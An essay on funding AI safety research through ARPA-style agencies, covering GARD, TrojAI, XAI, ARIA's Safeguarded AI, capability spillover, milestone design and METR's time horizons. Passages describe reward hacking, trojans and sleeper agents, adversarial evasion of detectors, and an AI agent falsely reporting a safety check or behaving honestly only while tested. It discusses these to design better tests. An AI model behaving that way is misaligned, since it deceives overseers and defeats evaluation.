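Safety research helps only if somebody uses it. DARPA and IARPA have an advantage over most research funders because DARPA can hand its results to the armed forces and IARPA to the intelligence agencies. *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency, lists the Defense Department as one of the model's main features because it is a customer with technical expertise and plenty of money.

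Much AI safety research needs a user other than the Pentagon. Only the company that trains a frontier model can change how it trains that model, and only a grid operator can put a verified controller in its control room. No ARPA agency can order either to do so. ARIA is probably in the hardest position, because it is a civilian agency with no equivalent of the Pentagon to use its results.

### How often do DARPA's results reach a user?

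The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find out how often DARPA's results get used. Its report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO concluded that DARPA had had some success in transitioning technologies to users, but it couldn't give a rate because DARPA defined and tracked transitions inconsistently.

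One of the disputed programs was meant to find ways to keep algae and barnacles off ships. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had gone on to further development. GAO didn't, because the funding had ended. The Pentagon had no standard definition of a transition, so each agency could choose its own. For example, if four programs out of ten reach a user, three go to another organisation for more work and three stop, the transition rate is 40% if only the first group counts and 70% if the second does too.

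Other figures have the same problem. In 2013 GAO found that the Pentagon's special programs for moving technology to users reported an average success rate of over 70%, but about a quarter of their projects had gone to bodies such as test centres for further development. Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* calls DARPA's record impressive, but says this judgment is somewhat subjective because an objective standard for success is hard to find.

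In a random sample of ten DARPA programs, GAO found four factors that helped a technology reach users: military or commercial demand, a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest, work with the organisations that might adopt it, and achievement of clearly defined technical goals. Demand and lasting interest mattered most, and both were generally visible when the program started. The sample is small, but GAO did not choose the programs for their fame.

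GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. DARPA left the job to program managers, gave them little training for it, and didn't regularly assess their transition plans when it reviewed their programs. GAO recommended regular assessments, more training and wider publication of technical data. The Pentagon partly agreed with the first two and rejected the third. It said DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a program, and that training tailored to each program suited managers who stay for only a few years. By 2018 the Pentagon had no plans to do more, and GAO closed all three recommendations as "not implemented".

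These findings are old, and DARPA now has a Transition Council that can pay for further work, so it may do better today. But the finding about demand is still useful for AI safety, because a manager can ask which organisation would use the result, and whether anyone there wants it, before spending tens of millions of dollars. The answer can change, though. The office that eventually took GARD's tools didn't exist when GARD began.

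### Where did the AI tools go?

The Pentagon formed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces. Matt Turek, the DARPA official who had managed XAI, told an audience in 2024 that CDAO was a "natural transition partner" and had received some of GARD's tools, DefenseScoop reported.

CDAO runs a collection of testing software called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides, lists three JATIC tools that came from DARPA programs: ART and Armory, both from GARD, and the XAI Toolkit. CDAO had found that military testers often lacked experience with AI, and that tools were difficult to scale across the military's many computer systems and missions. JATIC is supposed to make research software mature and simple enough for these testers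 to use.

With ART, this meant making a smaller version called HEART, which contains a selection of ART's attacks and defences, guides for military testers, and an interface that requires little programming. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM built HEART with JATIC and emphasised military uses such as drones and surveillance.

The XAI Toolkit took longer to get there. Kitware joined XAI in 2017, and a one-year follow-on project then paid it to build the first version of the toolkit, according to Kitware. The Pentagon later gave the company a $1.7 million contract for testing software. In November 2024, Kitware announced another $2.2 million from CDAO to continue work on the toolkit and a second one for testing robustness (Kitware 2024). Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* calls both "essential components" of the collection. Kitware has an interest in saying so, but CDAO did pay for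 more work. Reaching this point took seven years from the start of XAI, much longer than most program managers stay, and at least three further rounds of funding.

A place in JATIC is good evidence of transition, but it doesn't show whether testers have ever rejected or repaired a military system because of what they found with one of these tools. JATIC also began with image classification and object detection, which were the right targets for GARD's tools but are very different from the language models and agents that now cause most concern.

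There is less evidence that people use TrojAI's results. In the "Commercial and Governmental Impact" section of their final report, Reese and colleagues mainly discuss the damage that trojans could do, and they name no agency or company that uses a TrojAI detector. An intelligence agency might still use one in secret. Outside researchers have used the program's test models, although Reese and colleagues had hoped they would be more involved.

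There seems to be no public evidence that a leading AI company has used Armory or a TrojAI detector to decide whether to release a frontier model. But Turek said DARPA's teams had developed some of GARD's algorithms with researchers at Google, who could have used what they learned in their own work.

### What would make people want them?

The Pentagon could create demand through its own purchasing. For example, it could refuse to buy an AI model unless the seller let testers scan the weights for trojans. There is already some interest within the military. A survey quoted in CDAO's slides found that military programs were paying for their own testing resources and wanted central support. But a purchasing rule covers only what the Pentagon buys, and a company with many other customers might refuse those terms.

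Government safety institutes are another possible customer. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise to use a difficult tool and tell its makers what is wrong with it, but it lacks legal power. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed statutory access to models and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation. The best trojan scanners need the model's weights, so an institute can't use most of TrojAI's methods if a company only lets it ask the model questions.

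Laws requiring audits, such as Illinois SB 315, could create a market for auditing tools. How much such laws would help depends on what auditors have to check. They can confirm that a company followed its own safety plan by reading documents and interviewing staff, but they need something like a trojan scanner to look for hidden behaviour in the model.

Legislators are reluctant to require a test that doesn't exist, and companies are reluctant to develop one until it is required. An ARPA program can help by paying for the test first. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. If such a body existed, the next program like TrojAI would have a clear user for its results.

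AI companies don't need a law to make them adopt research that improves their products. But the research they adopt most eagerly may also make their models more capable, so moving research into use can conflict with safety.

### A test for capability spillover

Capability spillover happens when work meant to make AI safer unintentionally speeds up AI capabilities. Almost any useful AI research carries some risk of it, so a funder who accepted no spillover would fund very little. A better test is whether the work advances safety more than capabilities, compared with what would have happened anyway.

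Safety and capabilities have no common unit, but time can serve as a rough one. Suppose a program brings a secure controller for the power grid forward by ten months, and brings AI that could attack the grid forward by one month. The defenders have gained nine months. But faster AI also leaves less time to solve every other safety problem. If there are nine others, all equally important, and each loses a month, the whole gain disappears:

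net gain = s − n × c

Here s is how many months the program speeds up one defence, c is how many months it speeds up dangerous AI, and n is the number of safety problems, including the one the program is working on. If s = 10, n = 10 and c = 1, the net gain is zero. If s and n stay the same but the program speeds up dangerous AI by only a week, the net gain is nearly eight months.

Nobody can measure these numbers accurately, and safety problems are not equally important. The formula still shows why a small spillover can matter, because the benefit usually goes to one problem while the harm affects all of them. It also shows why it matters what would have happened without the program. If a company would have done the same work two weeks later, an ARPA program can't have sped up AI by much more than two weeks, but it can't have added much to safety either.

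The results of DARPA's and IARPA's programs do fairly little to speed up AI. A trojan scanner doesn't make a model more capable, GARD's manager says robustness slightly reduces accuracy, and XAI's guided zoom raised accuracy only slightly. ARIA's Safeguarded AI is a harder case because it depends on AI systems becoming good at mathematical proof.

### Should AI companies train on ARIA's proofs?

Dalrymple wanted AI companies to use the programme's tools for training. In his 2025 interview with ARIA, he said the companies were eager for new, difficult tasks for their next models, and that a set of examples such as verifying a firewall "could be invaluable for them". Because the toolkit is to be open source, any company could use it.

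Proofs are attractive for training AI models because a computer can check them reliably. When a model learns to program by trial and error, the usual way to score its code is to run it on some tests. The model may then learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the task is to write a program that sorts any list of numbers and there are five test lists, the model could pass by storing the five answers. If it must also supply a proof that the program meets its specification, the proof has to cover every possible list, and a small trusted program checks it. The model can still exploit a bad specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

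Dalrymple called this arrangement "a win-win". The companies would get better training tasks, and their next models would be better at using ARIA's tools, making those tools more valuable. Safety would benefit because AI could verify much more of the software that people depend on. Models that had fewer chances to cheat during training might also pick up fewer bad habits, though Dalrymple didn't claim this.

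The objection is that stronger reasoning is itself a capability gain. A model that can construct a long, exact argument about a firewall will probably also be better at other kinds of programming and mathematics, including the kinds used to build AI. Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'* reports Dalrymple's own prediction that by late 2026 AI would be able to automate a full day of research work. He thought this would accelerate capabilities further, because AI could then improve the mathematics and computer science it is built on.

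His best reply is that the companies will make this progress without ARIA. He expected many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive "by default", and the companies already have other proof software to train their models on, such as the Lean proof assistant. The Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and science, helped pay for Lean's development, and NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports the foundation's view that Lean has made AI-assisted proofs possible. Lean's example makes ARIA's contribution to capabilities look smaller, but it also shows that proof tools can end up speeding up AI as well as helping mathematicians.

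But ARIA's tasks seem unlikely to be invaluable to the companies and also make almost no difference to their progress, unless the tasks teach a narrow skill. For example, a model might become much better at verifying firewalls but hardly any better at designing new AI systems. Whether the tasks speed up AI therefore depends mainly on how far training on formal proofs carries over to other work.

ARIA could test this before releasing a large set of tasks. It could train one copy of an open model on its verification tasks and another on ordinary programming problems, with equal computing power, then compare the two on verification and on AI research tasks. If the first copy did much better than the second at verification but no better at AI research, Dalrymple's case would be stronger. Results from a small model might not hold for a frontier model, but the experiment would be cheap and would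 provide some evidence.

ARIA's work probably speeds up AI only a little, because its budget is tiny compared with what AI companies spend on improving their models' reasoning. But helping those companies train models is also the part of the plan that least needs ARIA's money. Companies have less reason to write careful specifications for a water system's firewall, and ARIA could pay for that without offering its work as training material. Once the tools and examples are public, however, ARIA can't stop anyone from training models on them.

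### Publish or keep secret?

Open publication made GARD's tools easier to adopt. Draper, GARD's manager, said in an announcement quoted by MeriTalk that the program was "taking a page from cryptography" by encouraging researchers to share ideas and tools. Cryptographers publish their methods because a good cipher stays secure even if an enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret.

Defences for AI don't yet have this property, as adaptive attacks show. An attacker could also keep adjusting a trojan until the published detectors missed it. Secrecy is also risky, because defences that outsiders can't examine may have faults nobody notices until a real attack. TrojAI hid the models it used for scoring, which protects the test but not a buyer who relies on a published detector.

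The conflict is sharper for software that checks other software. When a proof fails, the tool may show which input breaks the program, which helps engineers fix the fault but also helps criminals exploit it. Engineers have an advantage if the tool is available before the software is released, but this doesn't help with old software that nobody maintains. ARIA planned strict security for its cancelled machine-learning strand, but releasing the toolkit openly is consistent with that plan because the toolkit is less dangerous than a powerful model. ARIA could still reduce the risk by giving operators of critical systems access to the toolkit a few months early.

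Military users make full openness less likely. ART and the XAI Toolkit are public, but according to CDAO's slides, only people with email addresses from the military, other parts of the government or affiliated research centres can join JATIC's own site. A red team that finds a way to hide a tank from American drones has good reason to tell only the Pentagon. If the same trick would also hide a pedestrian from a self-driving car, the car's maker may never hear about it.

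### Whose safety problems?

Critics can also object that military and intelligence funders choose the safety problems that matter for their own missions. Turek told the same audience in 2024 that DARPA's core mission was to "prevent and create strategic surprise". About 70% of its programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. Since 2018 it had spent more than $2 billion on AI for national security through its AI Next campaign, compared with roughly $73 million on XAI. Some of the $2 billion may have gone to safety, but DARPA clearly also wants to make AI more useful to the armed forces.

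Military and civilian aims often overlap. Turek gave the example of a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. A defence against that attack might also protect a self-driving car from an altered stop sign. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Draper wanted the private sector to use GARD's work too.

Sometimes, though, a defence improves safety only from the funder's point of view. Suppose a dissident wears a patterned shirt that stops surveillance cameras from recognising her as a person. The people who run the cameras would see the shirt as an adversarial attack and want a more robust classifier, but that classifier would take away her only protection. Robust AI may also make commanders more willing to use autonomous weapons. This could mean fewer mistaken attacks on civilians or more attacks overall, and a program that measures only the classifier's accuracy won't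 find out which.

This bias is hard to remove because GAO found that user demand is one of the best predictors of transition, which gives DARPA managers good reason to pick problems the armed forces care about. We should expect DARPA and IARPA to fund work on deception, sabotage and unreliable equipment, and to neglect problems they have no use for. An intelligence agency is unlikely to pay for research on how to limit surveillance by AI, for example. DARPA's joint program AI Forge may broaden the choice of problems somewhat, since AI companies helped identify them, but those companies have their own interests.

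A civilian agency avoids the military's priorities, but it can still be too close to the industry. In 2026 Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, took a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic and intended to keep his position at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government would protect ARIA's independence and the commercially valuable information it has access to. She didn't accuse Clifford of influencing any programme. But ARIA is deciding how much to help AI companies train their models, and the public needs to be confident that it would be willing to decide against them.

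## Which AI safety problems suit a three-to-five-year program?

Among AI safety problems, verified software best suits a three-to-five-year program, and conceptual work on what alignment means is the worst fit. Most other problems fall in between. A program can measure progress on today's models, but it can't easily show that the results will hold for stronger ones, and AI may change a great deal before the program ends.

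### When does the ARPA model fit?

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) gives three conditions for when the ARPA model is suitable. The research should serve a mission, the technology should be near the start of an S-curve, and the existing system of companies, investors and grant agencies should be doing a poor job of developing it.

An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort people have put into it. Progress is slow while researchers work out the basics, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits. A program is most useful near the start, when researchers may be able to find out for a few million dollars whether fast progress is possible. Later, companies can see the profits for themselves.

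AI safety easily meets the condition about a mission. The S-curve condition is harder to meet because some safety problems have no agreed measure of performance, so progress on them can't be placed on an S-curve. The last condition depends on what AI companies do, which is changing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. A company has most reason to work on faults that could delay its own products, so a public program should probably look for problems that no single company would gain much from solving.

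Even when a problem meets these conditions, the manager also needs a measurable milestone, teams that can attempt the problem independently, and some reason to think success on the test would carry over to stronger models. The answers below are rough judgments, based partly on how earlier programs turned out.

| Problem | Measurable milestone? | Independent attempts? | Would success carry over? |
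|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Yes | Yes, one component each | Yes, while the proof's assumptions hold |
| Backdoor detection | Yes, for planted trojans | Yes | Doubtful |
| Robustness | Partly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Interpretability | Only for particular uses | Yes | Unknown |
| Detecting deception | Only for deception that testers induce | Yes | Very doubtful |
| The meaning of alignment | No | Yes, but hard to compare | Yes, if the answer is right |

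### Problems with a clear test

HACMS had a very good milestone in testing whether professional hackers could take over the aircraft. A computer also checks the proofs, so a manager doesn't have to rely on a team's account of its own progress. One team can verify a kernel while another verifies a radio link, as long as they agree early on how the parts connect. The results should also last, because even a very capable AI can't exploit a memory error that isn't there. It can still attack whatever the proof assumes is secure, such as the hardware or an operator's password, so those assumptions will need more attention as attackers improve.

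Backdoor detection is easy to test because the testers plant the trojans, so they know the right answers. But the detectors then learn about the kinds of trojan that the testers thought of planting. TrojAI's best language-model detectors were already unreliable on small models with slightly weaker trojans, so they probably wouldn't work unchanged on a model a hundred times larger. A new program could test for this by giving teams small models to learn from and scoring their detectors on much larger ones.

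A robustness score partly measures how hard the attackers tried, as the record of adaptive attacks shows. HACMS suggests a better milestone that specifies the attacker's resources and knowledge instead of a list of attacks. A red team might get six weeks, a fixed budget and full knowledge of the defence, and the defence would pass if the red team failed. This costs more and gives a less precise result, but performers can't pass by preparing for a published list. The result would still go out of date, since the same red team could do more in six weeks with better AI tools.

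### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers often want to understand a model for its own sake, and it is hard to say when they have understood enough. A manager can make the goal more concrete by asking what someone should be able to do with that understanding. The Oregon State team in XAI did this when it counted how many of an agent's ten known flaws people could find. For a language model, testers could train several flaws into the model, then give one group of investigators the interpretability tools and let another group only ask the model questions. If both groups found the same number of flaws, the tools would not yet be much use for auditing.

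That milestone would be a fair test of a tool but not of basic research. A team might discover something important about how language models store facts and still find no flaws for years. A program built around this milestone would probably cut that team's funding.

Detecting deception is harder still. An AI agent might report that it has run a safety check when it hasn't, even though its internal activity shows that it has the correct information. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, and the easiest way to get them is to instruct or train a model to lie. The probes that detected sleeper agents did very well on such models. But a model that had learned to deceive on its own, perhaps because false reports earned it better scores in training, might have quite different internal activity. A more capable model might also recognise the test and behave honestly until it was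 over.

A program could at least measure how a detector's performance changes with the size of the model. Suppose detector A has a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on models with one billion parameters, 0.95 at ten billion and 0.85 at a hundred billion. Detector B scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. A has the higher average, so an ordinary target would favour it, but B will probably do better on the next, larger model. A milestone that limited how fast the score could fall would be more useful than one that set a minimum score. Such a milestone still wouldn't rule out a sudden failure when models became able to recognise the test.

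### What should "aligned" mean?

Conceptual researchers ask what an aligned AI system would do. It might do what its user asks, what the user would want after thinking it over, or what is best for everyone affected. People also disagree about whether it should let itself be switched off when it has good evidence that switching it off is a mistake.

Errors in a specification can waste a lot of technical work, because a proof that an AI meets its specification is worthless if the specification would approve an AI that carelessly blacks out half a city. But nobody can write a schedule for finding a better definition. A manager could pay some researchers to propose definitions and others to look for counterexamples, but a definition that has survived 40 attempts to find a counterexample isn't twice as good as one that has survived 20. XAI's failed attempt to develop a computational model of explanation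 shows how hard it is to schedule theoretical work.

AI can't yet replace people in judging conceptual work either. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Future models may do better, but for now people have to judge this work, and they often disagree.

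A program can still pay for the conceptual work that its tests need. TrojAI, for example, had to decide whether an accidental shortcut in a clean model should count as a trojan, and training more test models couldn't settle that. Paying a philosopher to join the test and evaluation team might have been worthwhile.

### How a numerical target can mislead

Targets change how researchers spend their time. Suppose a team has ten months to improve a trojan detector. Each month of general work adds one point to both the detector's real-world performance and its test score. Each month spent studying the test's quirks adds three points to the score but none to real-world performance. A team that cares only about real-world performance will do ten months of general work and gain ten points on both.

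Now suppose the program requires a gain of 15 points. General work alone can't reach it, so the team has to spend at least two and a half months on the quirks:

test score = (7.5 × 1) + (2.5 × 3) = 15

real improvement = 7.5 × 1 = 7.5

The score is 50% higher than it would be without a target, but the real improvement is 25% smaller. If the program keeps only the highest-scoring team, each team has an incentive to spend all ten months on the quirks, which would produce a score of 30 and no real improvement.

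Nobody in this example has to cheat, and the researchers may not know which of their ideas will work only on the test. Hidden test models, which TrojAI used, help by making the test's quirks less rewarding to study. If a month spent on the quirks added less than one point, general work would raise the score more. Revising the test between phases should help for the same reason.

It also helps to have people review the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the measured performance of AI agents drops substantially when the whole result is judged, not just the parts an algorithm can score. A manager could ask a few experienced users to try each tool before a go/no-go decision, and take their opinion seriously when it conflicts with the score.

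The need for measurable milestones also affects which problems get funded. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers because a machine has to mark them. An ARPA agency that insists on such milestones will have a similar bias, and is likely to fund trojan scanners before research on whether an AI adviser gradually makes its users worse at thinking for themselves, even if the second problem matters more.

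### How much could AI change in 48 months?

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times human experts on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates how the agents' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

METR (2026) says that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America gives a faster rate of every four months. The growth during a program is then:

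growth = 2^(length of program ÷ doubling time)

| Length of program | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 48 months | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 60 months | 380-fold | 32,768-fold |

A 48-month program, the length DARPA planned for GARD, spans about seven doublings at the slower rate and twelve at the faster one. If AI agents could do one-hour tasks at the start, by the end they could do tasks of about 116 hours (three working weeks) in the slower case and 4,096 hours (two working years) in the faster case. A test based on the models available at the start might therefore be nearly irrelevant by the end, although the increase in task length doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI would be.

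These projections are very uncertain. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its mid-2026 task set. Those tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the uncertainty about human working times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Over 48 months, even a 10% error in a seven-month doubling time would put the growth anywhere from about 75-fold to 197-fold. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which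 might change the doubling time by more.

Naam thinks the METR chart is badly misleading about real work. Using company data, he calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his figure for Google.

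A constant gap would only delay the problem. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the time horizon on real work would trail the benchmark's by 20 months at the faster doubling rate, or 35 months at the slower one. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, a four-year program will face less difficulty than the table suggests.

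OpenAI's own figures are less comforting. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. This suggests that the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

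Naam and OpenAI could both be right, since he looks at 80% reliability and these success rates are much lower. Both levels of reliability matter for safety, because a company needs a defence that works nearly every time, but a criminal may be happy with an agent that fails three times out of four. The pace of progress also varies between types of task. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

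Program managers are therefore unlikely to be able to predict what models will be like in a program's last year. Even specialists struggle with much shorter forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later she thought this was much too low, because METR had already estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

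### Can a program move faster?

DARPA already has a quicker way to fund AI research, called AI Exploration. It announced the scheme in *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018) and promised that projects would start within three months of a call. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* says that researchers then have 18 months to establish whether an idea is feasible. DARPA announces topics from time to time rather than choosing them all in advance, so it can respond to new developments.

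DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024) allows each project three to nine months for a feasibility study and another nine to 15 months for a proof of concept, which DARPA can decline to fund. MeriTalk gives a combined limit of $1 million for the two phases. One topic it describes was improving estimates of uncertainty, which could help users decide when to trust an AI system.

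An 18-month, $1 million project seems well suited to finding out whether a safety idea deserves a full program. Eighteen months still spans four and a half doublings at the faster rate, but a three-month feasibility study spans less than one. Money is the main limit. The budget works out to about $670,000 a year, less than the smallest award DARPA told XAI applicants to expect. A team could use that to test a new kind of deception detector, but it probably couldn't train hundreds of models to test it on.

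Rolling calls shorten the delay between noticing a problem and paying someone to work on it. ARIA's quarterly reviews and AI Forge's six-monthly revisions should both help. But teams then start at different times and may face different tests, so a manager will find it harder to tell which team has the best method.

A manager can also revise a program's goal while it is running, as ARIA did with Safeguarded AI, but managers can use such revisions to hide a failure. One safeguard would be to keep a single test unchanged for the whole program, to measure whether the teams had improved, and to add a new test each year to check whether the improvement still mattered. This would cost more, but it would have been useful for TrojAI, whose detectors improved on image classifiers while the field shifted to language models.

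### Access to frontier models

Faster contracts won't help much if teams can study only small or old models. In late 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the speedup came from internal models that Anthropic had not released.

METR had far more access than most outsiders get. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and it would be more acute in an ARPA program, which might involve a dozen universities and companies, some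 of them working with Anthropic's competitors.

The cost of computing power is another obstacle. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million a year. Even the best-funded XAI teams could expect only about $2 million a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and many safety experiments need much less computing. Still, a university team that used AI as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do could spend its entire budget on two or three people's use.

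Agencies could negotiate for access and computing time before publishing a call, instead of leaving each team to ask for itself. To protect its secrets, an AI company could do what NIST did in TrojAI, running the teams' detectors on its own unreleased models and returning only the scores. An independent tester would have to watch, because the company might prefer not to report that a detector had found something. This would work for finished tools, but researchers usually need to look inside a model to invent one.

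### What keeps its value?

Supporters of longer programs can reply that the pace of AI matters much less for foundational research than for products. A correct theorem remains true when a company releases a new model. seL4's proof was still useful years later, when DARPA put the kernel in a helicopter, and faster computers hadn't made it necessary to redo the proof. Working out what kind of evidence would show that a model is deceptive might also help researchers for decades.

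This is a good argument against making every program short. If AI improves quickly, there may be little time to develop such foundations later, so it makes sense to begin before anyone knows which models they will apply to. The argument is weaker as a defence of four-year programs with fixed milestones, because milestones measure foundational work worse than any other part of the research. A result can also remain true but stop being relevant, as a theorem about image classifiers would if people no longer worried about those systems.

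Test infrastructure also keeps some of its value. METR introduced its time horizon metric in March 2025 and was still using the idea in November 2026, after several generations of models. The tasks became outdated much faster. METR expanded the set in January 2026, and by May it was warning that the set could no longer reliably measure the best models. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

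A program could plan for this by building software that lets testers add new models and attacks cheaply, and by setting aside money to pay for these additions after the research teams have finished. Armory, GARD's test platform, was designed to accept new attacks, but that is of little use unless somebody keeps adding them.

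## How does the model compare with other ways to fund AI safety?

An ARPA program manager keeps making decisions after the research has begun, whereas most funders of AI safety choose their projects and then wait for results. This takes a lot of a skilled person's time, so it is worth doing only if the manager can tell fairly early which teams are doing well.

### Grants, regrants and company teams

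A recent DARPA call on weaknesses in electronic markets shows how quickly the ARPA model moves. According to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs*, DARPA posted the call on 24 September 2026, with abstracts due on 22 October and full proposals on 7 December. Over 32 months, the share of tested conjectures that teams must settle rises from 70% in the first phase to 95% in the last.

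Peer-reviewed grants usually commit money for longer and change course less. One current example is the Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, though its latest winners study subjects such as quantum photonics, not AI safety. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that expert reviewers narrowed 451 white papers to 74 full proposals and then to 20 winning teams, which will share $150 million over five years. Later payments depend on progress, so a failing team can lose funding, but nobody is expected to reassign its work to a rival team. Civilian grants aren't especially fast either, as the NSF aims to decide on most proposals within six months.

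Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, tried to move faster. In February 2025 it opened a call for technical AI safety research, expecting to spend about $40 million over five months. Applicants began with a statement of up to 300 words, and staff aimed to respond within two weeks. Staff choose which projects to fund, much as a program manager would, but they don't direct the research afterwards. If a project fails, its researchers will probably find it harder to get another grant.

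The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is closer to an ARPA program because the institute published a list of problems it wanted researchers to solve. The project began in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, and offered grants of up to £1 million. The institute selects projects with the help of outside experts. It announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, by which time the fund had grown to £27 million. Spreading the money this widely makes sense for theoretical work, where nobody knows which approach is best, but no manager combines the results into a single tool.

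Regranting gives one person even more freedom. Manifund, a non-profit, has given AI safety experts budgets of $100,000 or more to distribute as they see fit. A regranter can back an unknown researcher within days, without persuading a committee. But regranters usually have other jobs, so they can't supervise a dozen teams, and their budgets wouldn't pay for the thousands of test models that TrojAI needed. When a grant produces nothing, the loss is small and the regranter's reputation may suffer.

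Some problems need one team of full-time engineers for several years. A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit that hires such a team to build something too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for investors. For example, the Lean FRO has been developing the Lean proof assistant since 2023 on a five-year plan. The NSF has a related scheme called X-Labs, whose call on quantum systems had a deadline in July 2026. Granted AI, a company that helps people find funding, says X-Labs teams can get up to $1.5 million in the first phase and up to $50 million a year in the next, after defending their proposal in person.

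Donors or an agency choose such a team at the start, and if it fails, there may be no rival ready to continue the work. But the arrangement is better suited to maintaining a tool. GARD's test platform, Armory, might have stayed more active if a few engineers had been paid to maintain it for five years.

AI companies can start a project in a day and give it their newest models, which no outside funder can match. But the executives who choose the safety work can also drop it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had left. OpenAI's researchers have since increased the time they spend on safety, but outsiders had no way to hold the company to its original promise.

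### The AI Cyber Challenge

Competitors for a prize choose their own methods and usually bear the cost of failure. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build software that could find and repair security flaws in open-source programs. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human help. The challenge also had a DARPA program manager, Andrew Carney, so prizes can be part of the ARPA model as well as an alternative to it.

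Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the challenge in *SoK*, using the organisers' records and the code of all seven finalists. Several of the researchers had competed, so they are not neutral, but they report their own systems' failures in some detail.

Forty-two teams entered the competition, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024 to the final a year later. The finalists' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs, including the network tool Wireshark, so they knew most of the right answers.

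A patch that fixed a flaw without breaking the program earned 3 to 6 points. An input that proved a flaw existed earned 1 or 2, and correctly judging an automated warning earned at most 1. Teams could also earn up to 7 points for linking their findings about the same flaw, but could lose up to 7 for linking the wrong ones. Delay could cut a submission's points by up to half, and a team that was right only 40% of the time on a challenge lost 13% of its points for that challenge.

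Fewer than a third of the patches submitted by Theori, a security company, were correct. The accuracy penalty dropped it from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

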